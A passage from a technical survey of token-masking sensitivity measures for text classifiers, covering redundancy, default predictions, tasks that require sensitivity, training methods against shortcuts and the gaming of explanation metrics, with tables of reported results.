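| Usual design | support for dementia | 0.026 | 0.014 | 0.007 |
| Usual design | size in either direction | −0.017 | −0.132 | −0.332 |
| Usual design with prompt | support for dementia | 0.030 | 0.043 | 0.026 |
| Usual design with prompt | size in either direction | −0.100 | −0.221 | −0.388 |
| DAPF | support for dementia | 0.008 | 0.006 | −0.032 |
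| DAPF | size in either direction | −0.051 | −0.094 | −0.180 |

These drops come from masking several tokens together, but they illustrate the problem. Masking the tokens that supposedly supported the diagnosis had little effect on any of the three classifiers, and at 50% masking it slightly raised DAPF's confidence in dementia. For DAPF at 5% masking, the standard deviation across five training runs was 0.016, twice the average drop.

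The classifiers do react to masking under the other ranking. When Ranjbar-Noiey and Parde used it to mask half the tokens, the probability of dementia rose by 0.18 to 0.39. Many of the tokens with large attributions may have been evidence against dementia. For DAPF, "okay" had the largest average attribution in either direction, and it counted against dementia. But a transcript missing half its words may also resemble disordered speech, in which case the probability would rise whichever words were masked. Masking the same share of tokens at random would help separate these explanations.

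DAPF used the transcripts. It was correct about 83% of the time, and a simple model given its internal state at the position of the diagnosis could predict the true diagnosis with an F1 score of 0.80, compared with 0.47 when the researchers shuffled the diagnoses. The low score more likely comes from the word ranking. Integrated gradients ranked "reach" and "cookies" among the words that most favoured dementia, but both describe the picture that all the speakers were asked about, and SHAP counted "cookies" as evidence against dementia.

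The choice of which class to track may also have lowered the figures. Ranjbar-Noiey and Parde tracked the probability of dementia for every transcript, and half the transcripts came from healthy speakers. If a classifier already gives dementia a low probability, masking evidence for it can't lower that probability much further. $S_k$ avoids this by tracking the predicted class.

An occlusion maximum far above $S_k$ suggests that the analyst has masked the wrong words. So does a prediction that moves in the opposite direction from the one the masked words' attribution scores imply. A random-token control as high as $S_k$ is a weaker sign, since it also occurs when every word contributes equally.

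### Tests that could not find an effect

A masking test can return a sensitivity of zero because it masked almost no text. The test for traces of the publisher in *FrenchNews-7* masked only four tokens across 199 articles (one byline, one section header and two web addresses), or 0.004% of the text. The F1 score was 0.819 before and after masking, with no change in any category.

At least 195 of the articles were therefore the same in both runs. Even if the four tokens came from four different articles, four unchanged labels are compatible with a true rate of label changes as high as 53%, at 95% confidence. Lowering this limit to 1% would take about 300 unchanged labels. The test would also have missed a fall in a label's probability from 0.95 to 0.60, because F1 changes only when a label does.

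The result shows that these markers are too rare in the sampled articles to explain the classifier's accuracy. It doesn't show whether the classifier uses a publisher's typical vocabulary or style, which no list of names and headers would capture. *FrenchNews-7* has better evidence on that question. The classifier's F1 score was 0.80 on articles from four publishers absent from the training data, compared with 0.85 on publishers it had seen. *Le Monde* made up 38% of the collection, but reducing its articles to the number from the next largest publisher did not significantly change the score on the new publishers.

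An analyst who uses $S_k$ to test for a suspected shortcut should average it over only the texts that contain the suspect word, and report how many such texts there are. If only four texts contain the word, the analyst needs to find or write more.

Rounding can also hide effects. Brom and Weigang also tested Jev, a classifier available only through a commercial service, which returns probabilities with two decimals. They split each request into words or short spans and deleted every possible combination. For 58% to 67% of these units, the probability of the full request was 1.00 with and without the unit. A reported 1.00 can be anything from 0.995 to 1, so rounding hides a change in probability of at most 0.005. But the analyst can't compute the change in log-odds, which is the usual check for saturation. Masking several words together may lower the probability enough for differences to show.

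### Default predictions

A classifier that always gives the same answer has an $S_k$ and $J_k$ of zero, and this can happen when it has learned nothing from training. Hahn and colleagues trained a BiLSTM, an older type of network that reads text in both directions, to judge whether one statement follows from another. Its accuracy was no better than chance, and its block sensitivity was about 0.5 for every input. They conclude that estimating a task's sensitivity requires a model that performs the task well. Comparing the classifier's accuracy with that of always predicting the most common class is enough to detect this case.

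A more accurate classifier can still have a strong default. Brom and Weigang gave their classifiers an empty request and a choice of five categories. With the empty request, the Portuguese classifier from the calendar example chose the same category as it did for the full request in 42% of cases, compared with about 20% expected by chance. Its default followed the training data. It chose whichever of the five categories was most frequent in that data in 66% of cases, compared with 15% before it was trained on this task. If a classifier already favours a category without any text, masking a few words that support that category may change little.

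An analyst needs to measure the classifier's output for an empty text instead of assuming that every class gets the same probability. *What You Read is What You Classify* (2026) found that a fully masked input did not produce equal probabilities in a classifier that averages its internal representations over all tokens, and that the classifier needed an additional correction.

Some classes are defaults. For example, a comment is harmless if it contains nothing toxic, so there may be no word that makes it harmless. Loncour and colleagues point out that an explanation that scores the words in a text can't highlight a missing one, such as "John", whose absence marked one class in their experiment.

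A toxicity classifier can look robust because its average $S_k$ is low, even if every "toxic" prediction depends on a single word. Suppose a classifier gives a comment log-odds of −4 of being toxic, and adds 6 if the comment contains an insult. It gives a comment without an insult a 0.98 probability of being harmless, and masking any word changes nothing, so $S_1$ is 0. It gives a comment with one insult a 0.88 probability of being toxic, which falls to 0.02 when the analyst masks the insult, so $S_1$ is 0.86. If 91% of the comments are harmless and contain no insults, as in the Wikipedia collection, and the rest contain one insult each, the average $S_1$ is 0.08.

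### Diagnostic steps

The table shows what to expect from five kinds of classifier that can all have a low $S_k$. The joint drop is informative only if the analyst has masked the right words.

| Source of the low score | Joint drop as k grows | After shuffling the words | With an empty text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Redundant keywords | sudden, once all copies are masked | little change | default prediction |
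| Many small cues, order ignored | gradual | no change | default prediction |
| Many cues that depend on order | gradual | large change | default prediction |
| Constant classifier | none | no change | same prediction as before |
| Class defined by absence | little or none | little change | usually the same class |

If the joint drop is also low, the analyst should check the ranking before concluding that the words don't matter. The analyst can repeat the measurement with a second attribution method and mask the words that either method ranks highly, or start from an empty text and add single words. In the OR example, removing $a$ from the full text has no effect, but adding it to an empty text raises the probability from 0.12 to 0.88. This contrast is a sign of redundancy, and testing for it takes two runs per word plus the runs on the full and empty texts.

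**Masking pairs** helps to find out which words replace one another. Let $D_i$ be the fall in log-odds when word $i$ is masked, and $D_{ij}$ the fall when words $i$ and $j$ are masked together. The difference

$$R_{ij} = D_{ij} - D_i - D_j$$

is positive if the words are redundant and negative if the classifier needs both. In the keyword examples it is 4 − 0 − 0 = 4 for OR and 4 − 4 − 4 = −4 for AND. For any two positive words in the counting example it is 1 − 0.5 − 0.5 = 0. Changes in probability would give a small positive difference there because of saturation, which the analyst could mistake for redundancy.

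Testing all pairs of the top ten words takes little compute because there are only 45, but a 200-word review has 19,900 pairs. Masking pairs also misses redundancy among three or more words. If "great", "superb" and "beautiful" each suffice for a positive prediction, masking any two leaves the third. The pairwise Shapley interaction index addresses this by averaging the effect of masking a pair over many versions of the text, with other words present or absent. Brom and Weigang tested the index by planting invented words in the training data, including two that were interchangeable. Even with rounded probabilities, it identified the kind of evidence with an F1 score of 0.90, compared with 0.77 for the contrast between removing a word from the full text and adding it to an empty one. Brom and Weigang consider the test valid only for redundancy, because the trained model had not represented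 the other planted rules in the expected form.

For short inputs, the effects of single units and pairs explain most of the variation in the classifier's output. Brom and Weigang divided each request into at most eight units and ran the classifier on all combinations, which takes at most 256 runs. A formula with one term for each unit and one for each pair explained a median of 86% to 93% of the variation in log-odds. Longer texts need coarser units, such as sentences, and the analyst can then look for the important words within the units that affect the output.

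**Masking phrases** tests for evidence that spans several adjacent words, as in "a gorgeous, witty, seductive movie". Hahn and colleagues rewrote every run of up to eight adjacent tokens, then split the text into seven parts and rewrote all combinations of those parts. This takes at most $8n + 256$ groups for a text of $n$ tokens, instead of the $2^n$ needed to test every possible group. On 20 film-review sentences of 8 to 11 words, it gave an average block sensitivity of 1.35, compared with 1.59 for a full search, and the two measures had a correlation of 0.95. Testing only single words gave a correlation of 0.81 with the full search, so on short sentences a single-word measure ranks texts fairly well even though it misses some of their sensitivity. An analyst can mask the same groups instead of rewriting them.

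**Shuffling the words** tests whether the classifier uses their order. The analyst shuffles each text about ten times and compares the average prediction with the original. An unchanged prediction is good evidence that word order had little effect on the prediction for that text. A changed prediction is harder to interpret, because shuffled text differs from the text the classifier was trained on. Pairs of natural sentences with the same words but opposite meanings, such as "The food was good, not bad" and "The food was bad, not good", avoid this problem. If the classifier gives both the same label, it has ignored the order. The analyst can also shuffle whole sentences, keeping the words within each in order, to test whether sentence order matters. If predictions change when words are shuffled but not when sentences are, the classifier probably relies on short phrases.

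**Scoring by class** means averaging $S_k$ separately over the texts assigned to each class. In the toxicity example, this replaces the misleading average of 0.08 with 0 for harmless comments and 0.86 for toxic ones. The analyst can then test the low-scoring class by adding words instead of masking them. Inserting an insult into a harmless comment raises the probability of toxicity from 0.02 to 0.88, which shows how much the prediction "harmless" depended on the comment containing no insult.

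## Why lower sensitivity need not mean better accuracy

Training a classifier to depend less on single words won't necessarily make it more accurate. The formula for $S_k$ doesn't contain the correct labels, and both of the outputs it compares can be wrong.

Two classifiers can have the same masking sensitivity and very different accuracy. Suppose a two-class classifier has a mirror image, made by replacing every probability $p$ with $1-p$. If the original gives "The plot drags but Streep is superb" a 0.90 probability of being positive, and masking "superb" lowers it to 0.55, then the mirror image gives the review a 0.90 probability of being negative, and masking "superb" lowers that to 0.55. The same holds for every text and every word, so an attribution method that explains the predicted class ranks the words identically for both classifiers. $S_k$, $J_k$ and the random-token control are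 therefore identical. But the mirror image is right exactly where the original is wrong, so if the original has accuracy $a$, the mirror image has accuracy $1-a$, for example 0.05 instead of 0.95.

Training on correct labels would hardly ever produce the mirror image of a good classifier, so sensitivity and accuracy could still be related among the classifiers people use. But this would need evidence, and some comparisons in earlier sections count against a simple relation. The two Wikipedia classifiers that Crothers and colleagues tested had nearly equal F1 scores but very different fidelity. Ranjbar-Noiey and Parde's three dementia classifiers were about equally accurate, but masking affected them differently.

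### Tasks that require sensitivity

In some tasks, an accurate classifier must have a high score. The extreme case is parity. The input is a string of $n$ symbols, each 1 or −1, and the correct answer is their product:

$$f(x) = \prod_{i=1}^{n} x_i$$

The parity of a string of 1s and −1s is 1 if the number of −1s is even and −1 if it is odd, so changing any one symbol changes the answer. If one symbol is masked, both answers are equally likely. A classifier that computes parity correctly and treats a masked symbol as equally likely to be 1 or −1 will therefore give the right answer a probability of 1 on the full string and 0.5 when any symbol is masked, so its $S_k$ is 0.5 for every k. A classifier that always answers 1 has an $S_k$ of 0 but is right only half the time on random strings. A classifier that adds up evidence from groups of fewer than $n$ symbols can't do better than chance,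 so there is no compromise between the two.

Neural networks tend to err towards low sensitivity. Hahn and colleagues trained LSTMs, an older type of network that reads its input one symbol at a time, on artificial functions of 7, 10 or 15 symbols. The networks learned low-sensitivity functions perfectly and in fewer steps, but did little better than chance on high-sensitivity functions even after 100,000 steps. A low sensitivity score on a high-sensitivity task is a sign that the network has failed to learn the task.

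Language tasks also differ in how much sensitivity they require. In textual inference, the classifier must judge whether one passage implies another. In one example that Hahn and colleagues discuss, a passage says that Steve Jobs resigned from Apple after its executives attacked him. This implies the sentence "Steve Jobs worked for Apple". Replacing "Steve Jobs" with "Chris Cook" in the passage breaks the implication, and so does replacing "Apple" with "Google" in the sentence. Hahn and colleagues found five separate places in this example where a rewrite could change the answer.

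They estimated the average block sensitivity of 15 language tasks, using at least 150 texts for most of them. A classifier known to do well on each task, usually RoBERTa, supplied the answers. Block sensitivity was low for simple text classification, such as judging the sentiment of reviews. It was highest for three tasks that require reasoning: textual inference, recognising paraphrases, and working out what a pronoun refers to.

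Hahn and colleagues then compared each task's sensitivity with how well three models performed on it. They measured performance as the proportion by which a model reduces errors compared with always choosing the most common class.

| Model | Correlation between a task's sensitivity and the model's performance |
|---|---|
| Average of word embeddings | −0.71 |
| BiLSTM | −0.82 |
| RoBERTa | −0.05 |

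The more sensitive tasks were harder for the two simple models but not noticeably harder for RoBERTa. This fits the idea that RoBERTa's earlier training on large amounts of text lets it learn functions that the simpler models can't.

RoBERTa supplied most of the labels, so the high sensitivity estimates might reflect its instability on strange rewrites. To test this, Hahn and colleagues had people label the rewritten versions of 60 film-review sentences and 30 inference examples. The sensitivities based on human labels correlated with those based on RoBERTa at 0.85 and 0.91. The inference task was still clearly more sensitive, so most of the difference comes from the tasks.

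Hahn and colleagues also expect shortcuts to lower a task's sensitivity, because simple cues then predict the labels. Shortcuts can also lower $S_k$. Suppose an inference classifier has learned that the word "never" in the second passage signals a contradiction. Masking "never" moves its prediction by 0.60 and masking any other word has no effect, so $S_5$ is 0.12. A classifier that compares the two passages might depend on five words, each moving its prediction by 0.40, so its $S_5$ is 0.40. Replacing the first classifier with the second removes the shortcut but more than triples $S_5$.

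### Familiar and shifted data

If a classifier relies on a shortcut, removing that reliance tends to lower accuracy on data like the training data, but can raise it when the data shifts.

Grunenwald, Crabbé and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling Spurious Correlations*, measured both accuracy and sensitivity to a known shortcut. They used the film reviews with planted actors' names that Eshuijs and colleagues had developed. Names appeared in 5% of the reviews, with Morgan Freeman's mostly in positive ones and Adam Sandler's mostly in negative ones. The researchers compared ordinary training with invariant risk minimisation (IRM), which needs training data from at least two sources. In one source, the planted name always agreed with the sentiment, and in the other it agreed 85% of the time. IRM discourages reliance on the names by adding a penalty when the best way to turn the model's evidence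 into a prediction differs between sources.

The table shows accuracy on test reviews with no planted name, with a name that agrees with the sentiment, and with a name that contradicts it. Sensitivity here is the drop in accuracy when a contradicting name is added, averaged over the two classes.

| Training | Sensitivity to the name | No name | Agreeing name | Contradicting name |
|---|---|---|---|---|
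| Ordinary | 0.186 | 0.759 | 0.870 | 0.574 |
| IRM, strong penalty | 0.049 | 0.716 | 0.726 | 0.671 |

The IRM classifier was less sensitive, but it was more accurate only on reviews with a contradicting name. On reviews without a planted name, its accuracy was about four points lower, which suggests that the penalty also suppressed some useful evidence. In a collection containing only these two kinds of review, the IRM classifier would be more accurate overall only if more than about 31% of the reviews had a contradicting name.

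A weaker penalty lowered the sensitivity to 0.146 and gave an accuracy of 0.745 over all the test conditions, compared with 0.739 for ordinary training and 0.704 for the strong penalty. With three training runs each and standard deviations of 0.004 to 0.008, the gain of 0.006 may be due to chance, but the loss under the strong penalty is too large to be explained that way. The sensitivity of 0.049 is probably an underestimate because, as Grunenwald and colleagues point out, effects in the two classes can partly cancel.

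They also ran nine experiments with stronger artificial shortcuts and reversed each shortcut completely in the test data. Compared with ordinary training, IRM lowered accuracy on familiar data by 2.2 to 11.7 percentage points and raised accuracy on the reversed data by 6.9 to 58.1 points. In an experiment on telling descriptions of thrillers from those of romances, ordinary training gave an accuracy of 0.812 on familiar data and 0.147 on reversed data, while IRM gave 0.790 and 0.728. A complete reversal is the most favourable test for a method that drops shortcuts, and a shift that only weakened the shortcut would produce smaller gains.

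In all these experiments, the researchers trained only a single output layer on top of a fixed network. IRM may work less well when the whole network is trained, since a larger model has more ways to satisfy the penalty while still relying on the shortcut.

### Training against dependence on single words

Grunenwald and colleagues knew which feature was the shortcut. Other researchers have tried to reduce a classifier's dependence on single words in general, or on whole categories of words.

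*MASKER* (Moon, Mo and colleagues, 2020) was an early attempt to make classifiers depend less on keywords. The researchers trained a classifier in the usual way and selected as keywords the ten words per class that received the most attention from it. They then trained a new classifier with two extra tasks. In one, it had to reconstruct hidden keywords from the words around them. In the other, the researchers hid about 90% of the words that were not keywords and trained the classifier to give every class the same probability, so that keywords without context would not be enough for a confident prediction.

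MASKER raised the accuracy of a BERT classifier trained on food reviews from 67.6% to 80.0% on sentences from film reviews, while accuracy on food reviews stayed at 96.5%. Across all six combinations of training and test data for sentiment, the gains ranged from 0.7 to 12.4 points. The method therefore seems to improve accuracy when the test data differ from the training data, without lowering it on familiar data.

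It is less clear that the method helps by reducing dependence on the keywords. When Moon and colleagues used only one of the two exercises at a time, accuracy on the film sentences was 78.8% and 79.5% with randomly chosen keywords, and 75.6% and 75.8% with keywords chosen by attention. So most of the gain in this case did not require finding the words the classifier relied on. But attention-based keywords did better in several of the other combinations.

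Moon and colleagues also report that the words receiving the most attention changed from domain-specific ones, such as "moonlight", to general sentiment words, such as "astonishing". A sentiment word is a better reason for a prediction, but it is still a single word, and masking it might change the prediction just as much. When the researchers tried to spread attention evenly over all the words, accuracy fell.

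A simpler method is to mask random tokens during training. *Token Masking Improves Transformer-Based Text Classification* tests this method on three models, with tasks that include sentiment classification of texts that mix Spanish and English. The table shows F1 scores for three masking rates.

| Model | No masking | 10% masked | 50% masked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multilingual BERT | 0.51 | 0.53 | 0.53 |
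| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 0.49 | 0.54 | 0.46 |
| TinyLlama-1.1B | 0.52 | 0.53 | 0.43 |

A little masking helped all three models, but heavy masking made two of them worse than no masking. The paper gives no results from repeated training runs, so gains of one or two points may be noise. In another test, the models labelled each word as a noun, verb or other part of speech, and results got steadily worse as masking increased. The paper attributes this to the large number of labels (17). Another likely reason is that the word itself is often the best evidence for its part of speech, so a classifier that learns to do without it loses accuracy.

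Masking is more promising if the researcher knows in advance which words should not matter. Seeberger, Freisinger and colleagues (2025), in *Generalizing to Unseen Disaster Events*, classified Twitter posts about disasters by the kind of information they contain, such as damage to buildings or requests for help. They trained BERT on earlier disasters and tested it on later ones. Place names, personal names, hashtags and numbers are typical of one event and rarely help with the next, so the researchers masked them at random during training. Their full method also included a second model to absorb the effect of these words, and separate attention weights for each type of disaster.

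| Collection | Ordinary BERT, F1 | Gain from masking alone | Gain from full method |
|---|---|---|---|
| HumAID | 68.6 | 0.5 | 2.1 |
| CrisisLex | 51.8 | 2.5 | 4.4 |
| TREC-IS | 50.4 | 2.2 | 3.7 |

These are averages over five training runs. Seeberger and colleagues report that the full method's gains over BERT are statistically significant, but give no such result for masking alone. Removing the masking from the full method lowered its score by only 0.2 to 0.8 points, so most of its improvement came from the other parts or from an overlap between them.

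To see what the classifiers had learned, the researchers trained a simple model to predict the type of information from each classifier's internal representations. For disasters in the training data, the simple model did best with representations from ordinary BERT, even though ordinary BERT did worse than the full method on new disasters. Words specific to an event were apparently useful as long as the event stayed the same.

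### Flatter attributions without higher accuracy

Harkare, Suresh Babu and Kulkarni (2026), in *Attribution-Guided Masking for Robust Cross-Domain Sentiment Classification*, tried to make the attributions themselves more even. During training, their method computes an attribution score $a_i$ for every token and selects the set $M$ of tokens in the top quarter by absolute size. It then adds a penalty to the usual training objective:

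$$L_{\text{mask}} = \frac{1}{|M|}\sum_{i \in M} a_i^2$$

The classifier can reduce the penalty by depending less on its most influential tokens. An optional second penalty keeps a text's representation close to that of a copy in which a language model has replaced those tokens.

The researchers trained RoBERTa on three of four collections (film reviews, product reviews, hotel reviews and tweets) and tested it on the fourth, with eight training runs for each combination. For comparison, they trained it with four methods that don't penalise attributions: IRM; Fish, which favours changes to the network that help in all the training domains; DRO, which concentrates on the domain with the largest error; and DANN, which removes information about the domain from the network's representations. The table shows F1 scores on the collection left out of training.

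| Method | Films | Products | Hotels | Tweets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attribution-Guided Masking | 0.903 | 0.935 | 0.881 | 0.706 |
| Fish | 0.906 | 0.944 | 0.892 | 0.707 |
| IRM | 0.881 | 0.936 | 0.909 | 0.706 |
| DRO | 0.896 | 0.944 | 0.895 | 0.703 |
| DANN | 0.903 | 0.941 | 0.893 | 0.688 |

On tweets, the hardest test, the new method matched Fish and IRM. Its results were more stable between runs, with a standard deviation of 0.015, compared with 0.021 for Fish and 0.034 for IRM. On hotel reviews it had the lowest score of the five. Harkare and colleagues trained ordinary RoBERTa on only one collection at a time, so their results don't show how much any of these methods adds to ordinary training on the same three collections.

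Their main measure, the gap between F1 on the training domains and F1 on the new one, can be misleading. IRM's F1 on tweets was no higher than Fish's, but its gap was smaller (0.238 compared with 0.247) because it did worse on the training domains.

Choosing the tokens by attribution may have had some effect. When the researchers chose them at random instead, the gap on tweets grew from 0.244 to 0.261. This difference is about twice its standard error, so it is suggestive but not conclusive. On the other three collections, random tokens worked about as well as those chosen by attribution.

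In heatmaps of a few tweets, ordinary RoBERTa's attributions are concentrated on usernames, numbers and abbreviations, while the new classifier's are spread more evenly. But the heatmaps use the same kind of score that the penalty reduces, so they aren't independent evidence that the classifier depends less on single words. The penalty can also fall because the classifier becomes more confident in the correct class. The attribution score is based on the slope of the training error, which shrinks as that confidence rises. Raising the probability of the correct class from 0.90 to 0.99 makes the slope of the error with respect to the log-odds ten times smaller, even if the log-odds depend on each word as much as before.

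Harkare and colleagues had first hoped to predict which transfers would fail. For 12 pairs of domains, they compared the difference in average attributions, which they called "drift", with the loss in F1. Three versions of the measure gave correlations of 0.21, 0.007 and 0.04. With only 12 pairs, the 95% interval around the first figure runs from about −0.4 to 0.7, so the test can't rule out a moderate relation. But it gives no reason to use attribution drift in place of labelled texts from the new domain.

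None of the five training studies measured $S_k$. The table shows what they did measure.

| Study | Accuracy or F1 | Evidence about dependence on words |
|---|---|---|
| Grunenwald and colleagues | familiar and shifted data | change in accuracy after inserting a name |
| Moon and colleagues | familiar and shifted data | words with the most attention |
| *Token Masking Improves Transformer-Based Text Classification* | familiar data and a new language pair | none |
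| Seeberger and colleagues | new disasters | information in internal representations |
| Harkare and colleagues | familiar and new domains | attributions |

A direct test would train several copies of a classifier with one of these methods and several without it, then compare their $S_k$ and their accuracy on familiar and shifted texts. The random-word results for MASKER suggest including a version that masks random words, in case any kind of masking produces the same gain.

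### Sensitivity as a substitute for labels

Some evidence does connect sensitivity with errors. Hahn and colleagues found that, within a single task, sentences with higher block sensitivity were harder to classify. On 445 sentences from film reviews, this held for the two simple models and, to some extent, for RoBERTa. Sensitivity to single words also predicted errors for the model that averages word embeddings, though less well.

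The sensitive sentences tended to combine positive and negative parts, as in "a painfully funny ode to bad behavior". A high score can therefore help an analyst find texts worth rechecking. But their mixed content makes these sentences difficult, and reacting less to "funny" would not by itself make a classifier better at interpreting them.

In *SMAB*, Pandey, Vashistha and colleagues (2025) propose word sensitivity as a stand-in for accuracy when there are no labels. To estimate a word's sensitivity, they use a language model to replace it in sentences from the dataset and check whether the predicted label changes. An algorithm selects which words to test more often, which makes the method practical for thousands of words. The resulting distribution shows how many words have low, medium or high sensitivity.

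The proxy for accuracy is this distribution's distance from a reference distribution, not its average. Pandey and colleagues divide the sensitivities into ten bins and compute the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two distributions. Sridhar and colleagues use the same formula to measure the bias caused by masking, but with the share of texts in each class instead of the share of words in each bin.

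In the main experiments, the reference was the same classifier's distribution on English texts. The further a language's distribution was from the English one, the less accurate the classifier tended to be in that language. The correlation between divergence and accuracy was −0.75 for a hate-speech classifier based on multilingual BERT, over eight other languages, and −0.91 for an inference classifier, over five (p = 0.03 for both). At one point the paper predicts a negative correlation with the *drop* in accuracy, which would mean the opposite, but the reported correlations are with accuracy itself. Pandey and colleagues found a similar relation when they compared different classifiers on the same language, using one of them as the reference.

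These results don't imply that lower sensitivity is better. Suppose 20% of words in the reference are highly sensitive. With two bins (highly sensitive and not) and natural logarithms, a classifier with 5% highly sensitive words has a divergence of 0.09, and so does one with 38%. A large fall in sensitivity can therefore produce about the same divergence as a large rise.

The correlations also rest on few languages, and those languages differ in other ways. A multilingual model usually represents some languages less well than others, which can lower the classifier's accuracy and also make the language model's replacement words less natural. Unnatural replacements would change the sensitivity distribution even if the classifier handled the language well. Pandey and colleagues limit their claim to the conditions they tested.

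The mirror-image argument applies here too. If all the labels of a two-class classifier are reversed, masking the same tokens still changes its label, so the divergence between the classifier and its mirror image is zero. The method therefore requires a reference classifier already known to be accurate, and reason to think that the new one hasn't failed in a way that preserves the distribution. Under those conditions, a large divergence could be a useful signal to collect labels for a sample of the new texts.

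### Optimising the score

If developers train a classifier to have a low $S_k$, the score may fall without any change in how the classifier treats ordinary texts. Hsia, Pruthi and colleagues (2023) demonstrated this problem with the comprehensiveness metric in *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks*.

Researchers added a component to a BERT classifier that recognised texts with their important words removed and changed the output only for those texts. On film reviews, with tokens ranked by attention, comprehensiveness rose from 0.18 to 0.89. The F1 score stayed at 92.4 because the classifier behaved as before on intact reviews. With the added component, even randomly chosen words used as explanations scored 0.65, compared with 0.38 for LIME without it.

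Hsia and colleagues raised a score on purpose, but $S_k$ can fall without anyone intending it, because training can make the classifier ignore the mask symbol or raise its confidence.

Developers who compare versions of a classifier therefore need the same precautions as for any two classifiers, including a masking operator not used in training and matched average confidence. To choose between the versions, they also need labelled texts, some similar to the training data and some in which the suspected shortcut would suggest the wrong label.
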